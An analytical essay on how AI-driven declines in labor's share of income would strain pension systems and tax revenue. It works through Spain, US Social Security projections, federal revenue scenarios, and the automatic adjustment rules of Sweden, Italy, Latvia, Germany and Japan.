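A pay-as-you-go pension system cannot sustain a return higher than the growth rate of its wage bill in the long run, as de la Fuente showed in *A simple model of aggregate pension expenditure* (2014). Esade's *Intergenerational transfers and the demographic challenge* estimates that current Spanish rules promise a real return of about 2.61 percent a year, while the system's real revenue grew by 1.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2024. Spain's promises therefore already exceed the limit, and the gap would more than double if its wage bill stopped growing in real terms.

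### Why revenue falls before spending does

When pay falls, pension contributions fall the same month, but pensions fall only years later. *The decline of labor income is another challenge for public pensions* (Díaz Saavedra and Díaz-Giménez, 2025) gives the example of a 45-year-old Spaniard whose salary drops from €40,000 to €35,000. At Spain's 2017 statutory contribution rate of 28.3 percent, the system would lose about €1,400 a year from then on. The worker retires about 22 years later with a pension based on the last 25 years of earnings, which are three years at €40,000 and 22 at €35,000, an average of €35,600. The pension therefore reflects nearly the whole pay cut, but the government saves nothing until the worker retires.

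Workers close to retirement lose very little of their pension. Someone who takes the same 12.5 percent pay cut at 62 and retires at 67 has average pay of €39,000, only 2.5 percent less than before.

The same arithmetic gives the size of the gap for the whole example country. Suppose the average wage falls by a sixth in a single year and then stays flat, GDP stays at 125, retirement lasts 20 years, and pensions follow the Spanish 25-year rule:

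| Years after the fall in pay | Contributions | Pensions | Deficit | Balancing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 24.0% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 23.6% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 22.3% |
| 30 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 20.8% |
| 40 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 20.1% |

The deficit hardly changes in the first ten years, because most retirees stopped working before the fall and new retirees' averages still consist mostly of higher-paid years. Before interest, the deficits add up to 45, or 36 percent of a year's GDP. The total would be 21 if pensions depended only on the final year's pay, and 65 if they averaged pay over a whole 45-year career.

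Pension reformers often recommend basing pensions on average earnings over a longer period to save money. Díaz-Giménez and Díaz-Saavedra (2024), in *Public pensions reforms*, estimate that averaging earnings over the whole career would cut Spain's pension deficit in 2070 from 6.2 to 3.6 percent of output. The reform saves money because people usually earn less when they are young, so including those years lowers the average. If automation cut wages late in people's careers, including the earlier years would raise it instead.

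### A simulation for Spain

Díaz-Giménez and Díaz-Saavedra simulated the Spanish economy with an overlapping generations model, in which people of different ages work, save and retire side by side. They compared a constant labor share with one that falls from 52 percent in 2018 to 40 percent in 2060. In their 2025 summary, which gives no yearly figures, they report that with a falling share, contribution revenue drops immediately, spending adjusts much later, and the deficit grows significantly in the coming decades.

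In another version, capital income declines along with labor income. Average wages then fall even more because there is less total income to share, and the pension system's finances get worse.

Their 2024 paper on pension reforms uses a detailed model of Spain with a constant labor share. People enter the model at age 20 and live to at most 100. They choose how much to work and save, whether to look for a job, and when to retire. Output per worker grows by 0.9 percent a year. The number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 rises from 32 in 2018 to 53 in 2070. Most pensions rise with prices, and the government raises the tax on consumption to cover the deficit.

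The left half of the table below gives Díaz-Giménez and Díaz-Saavedra's results as percentages of output. The right half is a rough estimate of how the falling labor share would change them, assuming that the share falls linearly and GDP follows the same path in both cases. In this estimate, revenue changes with the labor share of the same year, and each pension changes with the average labor share over the 25 years before the pensioner retired.

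| | Constant share: spending | Constant share: revenue | Constant share: deficit | Falling share: spending | Falling share: revenue | Falling share: deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| 2030 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 12.4 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| 2040 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| 2050 | 16.1 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 15.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 2060 | 16.3 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

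On this estimate, the falling labor share adds at most about 0.9 percent of GDP to the deficit, while aging adds more than 4 percent by 2050. The labor share's effect is modest because the share falls slowly, by about 0.6 percent of its level each year. If output per worker grows by 0.9 percent a year, average pay still rises a little, and pensions have decades to adjust.

If the same 12-point drop happened faster, between 2020 and 2030, the deficit in 2030 would be about 4.5 percent of GDP instead of 2.2 percent, because revenue would fall by almost a quarter and spending would hardly change.

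The estimate for the slow fall is probably too low, because it treats all pensions as if they followed past wages. In the detailed model, more than a quarter of retirees receive the minimum pension, which grows with output per person regardless of wages. If spending did not respond to the lower labor share at all, the deficit in 2060 would be 8.8 percent of GDP.

The baseline is also out of date because it leaves out the changes Spain approved in 2022 and 2023. Diaz-Gimenez (2025), in *Why the new Spanish pension reform is unsustainable*, reports that newer simulations to 2070 show those changes worsening the system's finances. IESE, the business school where he teaches, projects pension spending of 17.7 percent of GDP by 2050 if nothing changes, compared with 16.1 percent in the 2024 model.

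Economists also disagree about whether Spain's labor share is trending downward. Díaz Saavedra and Díaz-Giménez put it at 55 percent of GDP in the 1990s and around 50 percent now. Hernández de Cos and colleagues assumed that wages would stay at about 48 percent of GDP, their average from 1980 to 2015, and expected this share to vary only within a limited range.

The assumption that GDP stays on the same path matters most when applying these figures to AI. With ordinary growth, a labor share of 40 percent means lower wages than Spain would otherwise have had. But if automation raised output by 30 percent, the wage bill would be the same as with a 52 percent share and no extra growth. If employment also stayed the same, contributions and pensions in euros would hardly change, and the deficit in 2060 would be smaller relative to GDP than in the constant-share simulation.

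## What projections show for US Social Security

US Social Security would run short of money even if AI took no jobs. In 2025 the program collected $1,449 billion, about 91 percent of it from payroll taxes, and spent $1,609 billion. It covered the gap from its reserve, the trust fund. These figures come from *The 2026 Annual Report of the Board of Trustees* (2026), in which senior federal officials report to Congress on the program's finances.

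The Trustees expect the reserve for retirement and survivors' benefits to run out in the last quarter of 2032. Payroll taxes would then cover only 78 percent of promised benefits. Disability benefits have a separate, healthier fund. If Congress merged the two, the combined fund would last until the third quarter of 2034, after which the program could pay 83 percent of benefits, falling to 65 percent by 2100. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, calculates that paying benefits from current tax revenue alone would cut the pension of a typical worker retiring at 65 from about 36 percent of earlier earnings to about 29 percent.

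The Trustees project an average deficit of 4.42 percent of taxable payroll, or about 1.5 percent of GDP, over the 75 years to 2100. This is the gap between costs and income after counting the existing reserve and leaving one year's costs in the fund at the end. Congress could keep the program solvent through 2100 by raising the payroll tax from 12.4 to 16.65 percent in 2026, or by cutting everyone's benefits by 25.2 percent. Waiting until 2034 would require a rate of 17.3 percent or a cut of 28.5 percent.

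The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, makes its own projection. It simulates individual people with their earnings histories and families, whereas the Trustees start from national averages. Shin (2026), in *Social Security Outlook, June 2026*, compares the two:

| | Trustees | Penn Wharton |
|---|---|---|
| 75-year deficit (% of taxable payroll) | 4.42 | 4.65 |
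| Retirement fund runs out | Late 2032 | February 2033 |
| Combined fund runs out | Third quarter of 2034 | February 2035 |
| Benefits payable when the combined fund runs out | 83% | 86% |
| Benefits payable in 2100 | 65% | 60% |

The two projections agree partly by chance. Penn Wharton expects fewer births than the Trustees, which raises costs late in the century, but also smaller gains in life expectancy, which lower them. Both project that average wages will grow 3.7 to 3.8 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, so comparing them is a good check on the demographic arithmetic but doesn't test what happens if wages stop keeping up with output.

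### What the program taxes and what it pays

Employers and employees each pay 6.2 percent of wages, for a total of 12.4 percent. The tax stops at an earnings ceiling, which was $176,100 in 2025. A lawyer earning $300,000 and her employer therefore paid a total of $21,836, while five office workers earning $60,000 each and their employers paid $37,200 on the same total earnings. Employer-paid health insurance, dividends and company profits are exempt. After these exclusions, the contribution base is about 34 percent of GDP.

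The base has also shrunk relative to pay. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *What the 2025 Trustees’ Report Shows About Social Security* (2025) attributes most of the decline since 1983 to rising earnings inequality, which pushes more pay above the ceiling, and to the growing cost of untaxed fringe benefits.

Social Security ties a worker's initial pension to average wages. Suppose a woman once earned $20,000 in a year when the average wage was $25,000. If the average wage is $75,000 in the year she turns 60, the Social Security Administration counts that salary as $60,000, because she earned 80 percent of the average wage. It adjusts her earnings from every other year before age 60 the same way, averages her best 35 years, and applies a formula that replaces 90 percent of the lowest slice of earnings, 32 percent of the next and 15 percent of the rest. The boundaries between the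 slices also move with the average wage. From age 62 on, her pension rises only with consumer prices.

Suppose automation cuts the average wage by a sixth, to $62,500, just before she turns 60. Her old salary then counts as $50,000, the slices of earnings in the benefit formula shrink in proportion, and her pension is a sixth lower, even if her own pay never changed. A neighbor a few years older with the same career keeps the larger pension. The US formula passes a wage cut on to new retirees much faster than Spain's 25-year rule does.

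Like the formulas of other pensions tied to wages, Social Security's doesn't respond to job losses. If the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs first, the average wage even rises.

### What the Trustees assume about labor's share

The economic assumptions chapter in the online edition of the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) puts labor's share of GDP at 58.0 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 62.1 percent from 1969 to 2019. The Trustees assume it will recover to 61.2 percent by 2035 and then stay there. Their measure counts employees' pay and benefits plus the income of the self-employed, so it is broader than the measures the statistical agencies publish and gives a higher number.

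That recovery, from 58.0 to 61.2 percent, adds about half a percentage point a year to wage growth. It accounts for most of the difference between the Trustees' projected real wage growth of 1.76 percent a year until 2035 and 1.14 percent a year after that.

Even the Trustees' pessimistic projection, which includes a recession in 2026 and 2027, has workers' share of GDP recovering to 60.5 percent, above its current level.

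The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) explains this by the Trustees' belief that the shares of output "tend toward stable proportions in the long run". The same memorandum shows the ratio falling by 0.15 percent a year over the five decades to 2019 and by 0.91 percent a year from 2019 to 2024. It mentions AI only as a possible source of productivity growth. The actuaries expect any temporary boost from AI to help productivity growth recover from a slow stretch between 2007 and 2019 and reach the 1.63 percent a year they already assume. They don't add any further growth for AI, and they don't consider that the gains might go somewhere other than wages.

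The Trustees lowered their long-run assumption for labor's share in the 2025 projections, saying the new level better reflected historical trends (Social Security Administration slides, 2025). The 75-year deficit rose that year from 3.50 to 3.82 percent of payroll. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025) attributes the increase to a combination of causes, including the lower labor share and a slower recovery in birth rates.

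The official sensitivity tests don't isolate the effect of labor's share. The Trustees vary nine factors one at a time: births, deaths, immigration, real wage growth, inflation, interest rates, the fraction of earnings below the ceiling, and two measures of disability. The real wage test comes closest, but wages can grow slowly because of slow productivity growth, which also lowers GDP. The optimistic and pessimistic projections, in which the combined fund runs out in 2048 and 2032, change all the assumptions at once.

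This year's revisions allow a rough estimate. The Trustees raised their forecast of real earnings growth up to 2035 by 0.28 percentage points a year, which leaves earnings about 2.8 percent higher by then. According to Munnell, the faster growth in productivity and earnings reduced the 75-year deficit by 0.10 percent of payroll. (She finds the higher forecast unpersuasive, since the Congressional Budget Office expects much slower productivity growth.) The table below scales the 0.10 percent figure, keeping GDP on the Trustees' path and assuming that the lower share comes entirely from lower pay. For 2034 it also leaves benefits unchanged, because nearly everyone who will be retired by then has already retired or is close to it.

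| Labor's share of GDP in 2035 | Payroll, compared with the Trustees' projection | Benefits payable in 2034 | 75-year deficit (% of payroll) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.2% (the Trustees' assumption) | – | 83% | 4.42 |
| 58.0% (no recovery) | −5% | about 79% | about 4.6 |
| 52.9% (falls at the 2019–2024 pace) | −14% | about 73% | about 4.9 |

The effect on the 75-year deficit is surprisingly small. This is not good news for anyone under 60, because the deficit stays small only if their pensions shrink along with wages. The picture is much worse if the same loss of payroll comes from fewer jobs. Costs average roughly 18 percent of payroll over the 75 years, so 5 percent fewer workers at unchanged pay would add about one percentage point to the deficit, or five times as much as 5 percent lower pay. (That somewhat overstates the difference, since people who spend years out of work eventually claim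 smaller pensions.)

### How AI could reduce the federal debt

Economists who study the whole federal budget reach more optimistic projections. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) add four AI-boom scenarios to the office's projections. The scenarios differ in the growth of total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labor and capital, and the paper does not assign them probabilities.

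| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Workers | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years (points of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | No change | Everyone, in proportion | +16% | −39 |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | No change | The richest fifth | +16% | −49 |
| Some jobs lost | 0.5 points | −2% | The richest fifth | +16% | −49 |
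| Capital takes all | 1 point | −6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | +35% | −49 |

Debt falls more when gains are unequal because rich households pay a higher average federal tax rate, 25.9 percent compared with 20.6 percent overall. The loss of 2 percent of workers doesn't change the result because Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up the missing hours or skills.

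In the "capital takes all" scenario, wages for people who keep their jobs are no higher than they would have been without the boom. Productivity grows twice as fast as in the unequal-gains scenario, so Dynan and colleagues double that scenario's effect on the debt. They then apply a lower tax rate to the extra income, because it is all capital income. They estimate that the federal rate is about 10 percent on new investment that just covers its costs, and about 28 percent on profits beyond that and on income from existing assets. The average is 19 percent, which they reduce to 15 percent to allow for evasion. If the extra income had gone to workers as well as owners and been taxed at 25.9 percent, the debt would have fallen by 94 points instead of 49.

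### Why most of that gain may not last

Dynan and colleagues attribute 30 points of the 39-point improvement in the shared-gains scenario to spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Another 7 points come from existing debt being smaller relative to a bigger economy, after subtracting the cost of higher interest rates, and only 2 come from higher tax revenue.

Spending lags behind economic growth for several reasons. Social Security pensions already in payment rise with prices, however fast the economy grows. The budget projections keep Medicare spending on its old path for the first ten years. Funding for defense, transport, research and the other programs that Congress funds each year rises only with inflation at first, and in this scenario it is down to 4.5 percent of GDP by 2056, compared with 6.1 percent in 2025.

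Congress has not done this in the past. Defense spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and spending on other annually funded programs has shown none for six decades. Dynan and colleagues therefore warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory".

This matters even more in the "capital takes all" scenario. Doubling the spending lag, as they double the total, makes it worth around 60 points of GDP, more than the whole 49-point improvement. By this rough estimate, if Congress let spending keep up with GDP, the debt would end up at or above the level projected without the boom. The government would tax the extra output at a lower rate than the rest of the economy.

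Dynan and colleagues also leave out the tax revenue lost when machines replace 6 percent of workers and their wages become capital income, which the government taxes less. They argue that the effect may be small, since displaced workers might be mostly low-paid. A rough calculation supports them. The lost wages would be about 3.6 percent of what GDP would have been. If those workers paid the average federal rate of 20.6 percent and capital pays 15 percent, the Treasury loses about 0.2 percent of GDP a year by the end of the 30-year projection. Even at the 25.9 percent rate of the richest fifth, it loses about 0.4 percent. Because the job losses build up gradually, this adds only two to four percentage points of GDP to the debt over the 30 years, before interest.

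### A better budget and a worse trust fund

When income shifts from labor to capital in this way, Social Security loses all the payroll tax on it, because the payroll tax rate on capital income is zero. The table applies the "capital takes all" scenario to the Trustees' projected costs for 2050. It sets GDP without the boom at 100 and assumes that benefits stay as projected, because average pay doesn't change in this scenario.

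| | Without the boom | Capital takes all |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 135 |
| Taxable payroll | 36.0 | 33.8 |
| Social Security income, excluding interest | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Social Security costs | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Yearly gap | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Gap as a share of taxable payroll | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Benefits payable out of current income | 78% | 74% |
| Costs as a share of GDP | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Federal tax on the extra income, at 15% | – | 5.3 |

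The federal government collects an extra 5.3, more than three times the pension gap, yet the trust fund is in a worse position than before. By law, payroll taxes, income tax on benefits and interest pay for Social Security, and the Social Security Trustees note that the funds have almost no authority to borrow. Once the reserve is gone, pensions would fall to what those revenues cover, even if income tax receipts were growing rapidly, unless Congress passed a law to transfer the extra money to the fund.

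The Congressional Budget Office's projections of federal debt assume that retirees will keep receiving full benefits after the trust fund runs out. A budget forecast can therefore look healthy even though current law calls for benefits to be cut by a quarter at that point.

Retirees would also fall behind in this scenario because neither new nor existing pensions would rise with economic growth. Social Security would shrink from 6.1 to 4.5 percent of GDP without a vote to cut it. Dynan and colleagues add that people who spend several years without work would earn fewer credits and receive smaller pensions unless Congress changed the formula.

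### When the tax base itself shrinks

Price and Suresh (2026), researchers at the policy research institute RAND, are much more pessimistic about federal revenue, mainly because they don't assume that economic growth makes up for the lost wages. Their paper, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, sorts scenarios by whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether companies sell AI at monopoly prices or at roughly what it costs to run. They apply this framework to a hypothetical economy in which AI displaces all human labor and to a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

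AI pricing determines where the lost wages go. If AI companies have monopoly power, most of the wages become profits, which the government can tax. But Price and Suresh find that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. If AI is cheap, competition lowers prices, so customers receive the savings and there is little profit to tax. Established companies may also lose business to cheap AI services and pay less tax.

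Taxes on labor bring in about two thirds of federal revenue, so losing 10 percent of labor income at average pay would reduce federal revenue by about 7 percent. Taxing the resulting profits at half the rate would recover up to half of that loss.

| 10 percent of workers displaced | AI sold at monopoly prices | AI sold at about cost |
|---|---|---|
| They find similar jobs | A shock the size of a recession, then labor taxes recover | The same, but with weaker corporate taxes |
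| They don't find jobs | At least 3 percent of federal revenue lost | 7 percent or more lost |

These losses would be larger if AI replaced well-paid people first, as Price and Suresh expect, because income tax rates rise steeply with pay. Social Security's losses would instead be smaller, because the payroll tax applies only to earnings below a ceiling. Losing a $300,000 lawyer's job would cost the trust fund about as much as losing three $60,000 jobs. If well-paid people were not replaced first, the program would lose about a tenth of its payroll revenue in both scenarios where workers stay jobless, whether or not AI companies are profitable.

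AI that lowers prices could even be worse for the trust fund than AI that raises profits. The Trustees explain that lower inflation reduces payroll tax revenue right away but reduces benefits only after a delay, so a fall in prices would widen the funding gap.

RAND's two publications seem to disagree about how much revenue is at stake. Price and Suresh write that individual and payroll taxes, both of which they describe as taxes on labor income, made up 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a shorter summary published three months later, puts labor taxes at about two thirds of federal revenue. The figures probably differ because people also pay individual income tax on dividends, interest, capital gains and business profits, which are capital income. Two thirds is the better figure for judging how much revenue automation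 could destroy. The summary also forecasts less displacement, 10 to 15 percent of hours worked over the next 15 years.

### How far labor's share can fall before revenue does

ITIF's threshold for falling tax revenue, a drop of about five points in labor's share within one year, is consistent with RAND's warnings once the assumptions are taken into account.

Take RAND's finding that the government taxes profits at about half the rate of wages. If t is the tax rate on labor income and λ is labor's share, then

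revenue = output × (tλ + ½t(1 − λ)) = t × output × (1 + λ)/2

Losing a dollar of wages to profits thus costs only half the tax on that dollar, and growth can make up the rest. Payroll tax revenue is simply proportional to output × λ, with nothing coming back from profits. Starting from a labor share of 60 percent, this is how much output has to rise to keep each kind of revenue level:

| Labor share falls to | To hold total federal revenue | To hold payroll tax revenue |
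|---|---|---|
| 55% | +3% | +9% |
| 45% | +10% | +33% |
| 30% | +23% | +100% |
| 0% | +60% | Impossible |

The Trustees expect output and prices together to grow by about 3.9 percent a year. At that pace, total revenue in dollars would not fall in a year when the labor share dropped by as much as six points, so ITIF's threshold of five points is reasonable by that measure. But payroll tax revenue would fall after a drop of just over two points.

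The threshold is also a weak test, because revenue that only stays level in dollars falls behind benefit payments as pensions rise with prices every year and the number of retirees grows. ITIF's figure also covers only a single year. If the share fell by three points a year for five years, it would never cross the threshold, but it would end up at 45 percent.

ITIF's argument fits the RAND cases in which people find similar jobs, and even in those cases Price and Suresh expect a shock the size of a recession. At the other extreme, under full displacement with AI sold at monopoly prices, an economy 60 percent larger could in principle fund the rest of the government at today's tax rates, but Social Security would have no payrolls to tax.

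The extreme scenario for 2030 that Korinek and colleagues modeled falls in between. By the formula above, total federal revenue would be about 20 percent higher than without AI, while payroll tax revenue, like the wage bill, would hardly change.

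## How automatic adjustment rules would respond

Some governments have written rules into law that change pensions or contributions without a vote. About two thirds of OECD countries had at least one such rule in 2021, according to De Tavernier and Boulhol's survey for the OECD. Many of these rules raise the retirement age or lower new pensions as people live longer. Others follow wages, employment or GDP, and a fall in labor income would trigger them.

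### Accounts with no savings in them

Sweden, Italy, Latvia, Norway and Poland use notional accounts, which earn interest at a rate set by law but hold no assets. When a worker retires, the government divides her balance by roughly the number of years she can expect to live to set her annual pension. *Orange rapport 2025*, the annual accounts of the Swedish pensions agency (Pensionsmyndigheten), lists a divisor of 16.54 for someone born in 1958 who retired at 66, so a balance of 3 million kronor would give a starting pension of about 181,000 kronor a year.

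Since pay-as-you-go can return only the growth of the wage bill, a textbook notional system applies that growth to workers' accounts and to pensions in payment alike. No OECD country follows the textbook exactly, and Germany and Japan use different formulas altogether:

| | What raises the pension rights of workers | What raises pensions in payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Average earnings | Average earnings, minus 1.6 points |
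| Italy | GDP | Prices |
| Latvia | The wage bill | Prices, plus part of the real growth of the wage bill |
| Germany | Average earnings, less a deduction when there are more pensioners per contributor or the contribution rate rises | The same |
| Japan | Average wages, less a deduction when there are fewer contributors | Normally prices, less the same deduction |

(The entries for Italy, Latvia, Germany and Japan are the rules as De Tavernier and Boulhol described them in 2021. They put the Latvian "part" at 75 percent in one place and 50 percent in another.)

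Swedish accounts follow the average wage, so they ignore the number of people earning it. Sweden deals with that through a second rule, known as the brake. Each year the agency calculates

balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer fund) / pension liabilities

The contribution asset is one year's contributions multiplied by the time an average krona spends in the system. That time is about 31 years, because workers pay the krona in at 45, on average, and pensioners receive it at 76. At the end of 2025 the contribution asset was 11,370 billion kronor, the buffer fund 2,234 billion and the liabilities 11,859 billion, so the ratio of assets to liabilities was 1.147. If the ratio falls below 1, the agency reduces both the interest on accounts and the yearly increase in pensions until the system balances again. This brake works with a two-year delay, so the ratio for 2025 applies to 2027.

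German workers earn points, one for each year at average pay, and the pension is the number of points times a point value that the government resets every July. A 1 percent rise in the number of pensioners per contributor lowers the point value by 0.25 percent. The contribution rate must rise when the system's reserve is about to fall below a fifth of one month's pension spending, and a higher rate also lowers the point value.

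Japan reduces its annual pension increase by the percentage fall in the number of contributors, averaged over three years, plus a fixed 0.3 percentage points for longer lives. The deduction can cancel the increase but can't reduce a pension in money terms. Japan adopted this rule in 2004 but did not apply it until 2015.

### Fewer jobs or lower pay

Return to the example country, where workers earn $40,000 and retirees receive $24,000, and suppose again that automation raises GDP by a quarter and cuts the wage bill by a sixth, through either lost jobs or lower pay. With prices unchanged, each country's rule would do the following:

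| | One job in six disappears | Pay falls by a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Nothing until the brake starts, two years later | Accounts and pensions fall by a sixth the next January |
| Italy | Accounts grow by a quarter, pensions in payment stay the same | The same |
| Latvia | Accounts fall by a sixth, pensions in payment by 8 to 12.5 percent | The same |
| Germany | Pensions stay the same, the contribution rate rises to 24 percent | The same |
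| Japan | The rule calls for a cut of about a sixth but can only withhold future increases | No extra deduction, but lower new pensions |

Swedish retirees are badly exposed to lower pay and fairly well protected against job losses. After a pay cut, the contribution asset and the liabilities shrink together while the buffer fund keeps its value, so on the 2025 figures the balance ratio would rise to about 1.18. The agency would be reporting a stronger system just after it had cut every pension by a sixth. Retirees might get a little of this back. Under a law in force since August 2026, IPE reports, Sweden will share out part of the surplus when the ratio exceeds 1.15. (The ratio for 2027 falls just short of that.)

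If one Swedish job in six disappeared instead, the contribution asset would drop from 96 to 80 percent of liabilities and the balance ratio to about 0.99. Sweden now applies only a third of any shortfall each year, so the brake would take 0.4 percent off pensions in its first year. The buffer fund would absorb most of the shock. In 2025 it held enough to pay 5.8 years of pensions, according to Pensionsmyndigheten. By the same arithmetic, Sweden could lose about 15 percent of its contributions before the brake started. The margin is probably larger, because unemployed people keep earning pension rights, which dampens swings in the ratio.

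Latvia's system is the closest to the textbook notional-account design. A worker with 100,000 euros in her account would see it fall to about 83,000, whether the country had lost jobs or wages had fallen. A 60-year-old would be hurt more than a 25-year-old, who has a much smaller account and more years to rebuild it. The figure for pensions in payment assumes that the formula can cut pensions as well as raise them.

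In Germany the outcome depends on inflation, because the law doesn't allow the point value to fall in money terms. With flat prices, contributors or the federal budget would at first pay for the whole gap. If prices and pay were otherwise rising fast enough for the formula to take effect without cutting the point value, retirees would bear the full cost of lower pay, and their pensions would end up a sixth lower than without the shock. Retirees and contributors would share the cost of job losses. The number of pensioners per contributor would rise by 20 percent, which would take 5 percent off pensions, and the higher contribution rate would take off about 3 percent more. Pensions would end up about 8 percent lower, and the contribution rate would be 22.2 percent.

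Japanese retirees would lose purchasing power gradually. With inflation at 2 percent, withholding the yearly increase cuts a pension's purchasing power by about 2 percent a year, and the fixed 0.3-point deduction uses up part of that. Applying the full deduction for the loss of a sixth of all contributors would take roughly eleven years, if the part Japan could not apply in one year carried over to the next. The government can also suspend the deductions if it expects the standard pension to fall below 50 percent of pay. In the meantime, the reserve or younger people would have to cover the difference.

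### When the index goes up and contributions go down

Average-wage indexation can raise pensions while contributions fall if the workers who lose their jobs are low earners. Suppose 50 of the 300 workers earn $20,000 and the other 250 earn $44,000, so the average is still $40,000. If the 50 low-paid jobs disappear, the average wage rises by 10 percent while the wage bill falls by about 8 percent. Pensions indexed to the average wage rise to $26,400 and cost $2.64 million, but contributions bring in only $2.2 million.

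Sweden's brake would correct this, but late, so retirees would get a raise first and then lose it over several years. On the 2025 figures, the balance ratio would drop to 0.97, compared with 1.07 if contributions fell by as much but the average wage did not change. The Swedish index averages the income of everyone aged 16 to 65 who has any pensionable income, so people who stay in the count on a lower income pull the average down. The problem arises when people drop out of the count altogether.

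AI may well replace better-paid workers first, in which case the error would run the other way. If the 50 lost jobs had paid $60,000 and the remaining 250 paid $36,000, the average wage would fall by 10 percent even though no remaining worker had taken a pay cut, and pensions would fall with it. The Swedish index also counts pay above the contribution ceiling, which gives the highest earners extra weight.

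GDP indexation, the method Italy uses, has a bigger flaw. De Tavernier and Boulhol point out that GDP grows at the same rate as the wage bill only if the labor share is constant, which it is not in this scenario. In the example, the government would raise a 100,000-euro account to 125,000 euros, though contributions could support only 83,000.

A slower change would not help much. If GDP grew by half over ten years while the labor share fell from 60 to 40 percent, the wage bill would end where it started, but every account opened before the change would have grown by half. Italy has no balancing mechanism, so contributors or taxpayers would have to pay the difference. The shortfall would eventually end, because once the labor share settled, GDP and the wage bill would grow together again, and the oversized accounts would gradually turn into pensions that end when their owners die.

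Italy's method of converting accounts into pensions adds to the problem. It assumes the wage bill grows 1.5 percent a year in real terms, and Italy doesn't adjust pensions in payment if growth is slower. With a flat wage bill, the system would run a deficit on each new group of retirees even if their accounts were the right size.

One could defend GDP indexation as a way to give older workers a share of the gains from automation. But people already retired would get none of that share, since their pensions follow prices, and the gains would have to reach the pension system through some tax other than a contribution on wages. In 2025 the OECD, concerned about falling birth rates rather than AI, suggested that countries could tie pensions to total contributions or a proxy for them. In a country that was automating quickly, wage-bill growth would remain a good proxy, but GDP would not.

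### Sweden's brake after 2008

Sweden is the best test of such a rule because it had the most complete one when the financial crisis came. The balance ratio fell below 1 for the first time in 2008, mainly because the shares and other assets in the buffer fund had lost value. The rule therefore required an adjustment in 2010.

Pensions were due to fall by 1.3 percent that year even without the brake, because wages had grown slowly. The brake would have increased the cut to 4.6 percent, according to *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism* (Barr and Diamond 2011). The government changed the calculation before the cut took effect, which made the first reduction smaller and left more to make up later. Pensions still fell in both nominal and real terms. The government also cut taxes on pension income to compensate retirees. This moved part of the cost to the general budget,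 a shift that notional accounts are supposed to prevent.

Barr and Diamond noticed that the brake treats workers and retirees differently even when the system recovers completely. Suppose wages grow by 5 percent a year, and the brake limits interest on accounts to 4 percent for two years, followed by a catch-up rate of 6 percent for two more. A worker who starts with 1,000 kronor and adds 100 a year ends up with 1,672 kronor, compared with 1,668 at a steady 5 percent, because the catch-up rate also applies to money paid in during the slump. A retiree with a pension of 100 kronor returns to the normal level in the fourth year but never recovers the 4 kronor lost before then.

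They argued that retirees should carry less of the risk, since they can't easily work more to make up for a loss. They proposed applying the brake to only a fifth of wage growth, which would have reduced the 2010 cut from 4.8 to 2.2 percent after inflation. They also suggested slowing the brake down, which Sweden did in 2017 when it began spreading each correction over three years.

Neither fix would do much for retirees in a lasting fall in labor income, because both depend on a later recovery. If the jobs don't come back, softening the brake makes it last longer, and later retirees pay for the benefits that current retirees kept.

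Sweden's pension system has had a comfortable margin since then. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2020* shows that the pandemic did not trigger the brake. The ratio stays above 1 in all three of the agency's 75-year scenarios, according to European Pensions' *75-year projections confirm long-term financial stability of Swedish income pension system*.

### Whether governments keep to the rules

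*Rebuilding state pension systems with fairness and urgency* (Diaz-Gimenez, 2026) uses Sweden as its main example to argue that the most resilient pension systems adjust contributions or benefits automatically and independently of politics. This is right about solvency, because a system that credits only what contributions can pay for can't build up promises it is unable to keep.

But a notional system has a fixed contribution rate, so every adjustment that keeps it solvent falls on benefits, as Bosworth and Weaver explain in *Social Security on Auto-Pilot* (2011). Ole Settergren, who was responsible for developing the Swedish brake, acknowledged in *Financial and Inter-generational Balance?* (2003) that financial stability of this kind "inevitably entails a risk" to the value of pensions.

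Governments have often backed out when the risk materialized:

- Spain tied pension increases to the system's finances in 2013, with a minimum of 0.25 percent a year. Pensions rose by exactly that minimum every year from 2014 to 2017. Pensioners protested, parliament went back to raising pensions with prices, and in 2019 Spain suspended the rule.
- Italy was due to lower new pensions in 2005 to reflect longer lives, the first such update in ten years. The government put it off until 2010 because the cut was so large.
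- Germany legislated a deduction for longer lives in 1997, and a new government withdrew it a year later. A 2018 law then guaranteed a pension of at least 48 percent of pay after deductions for an average earner with a 45-year career, and capped the contribution rate at 20 percent, both until 2025. With benefits and contributions both fixed, only the federal budget could adjust.
- The Netherlands had a similar rule for funded pensions, which forced funds with too few assets to cut benefits. After several had done so, the government lowered the level of funding at which cuts became compulsory from 104.2 to 90 percent.

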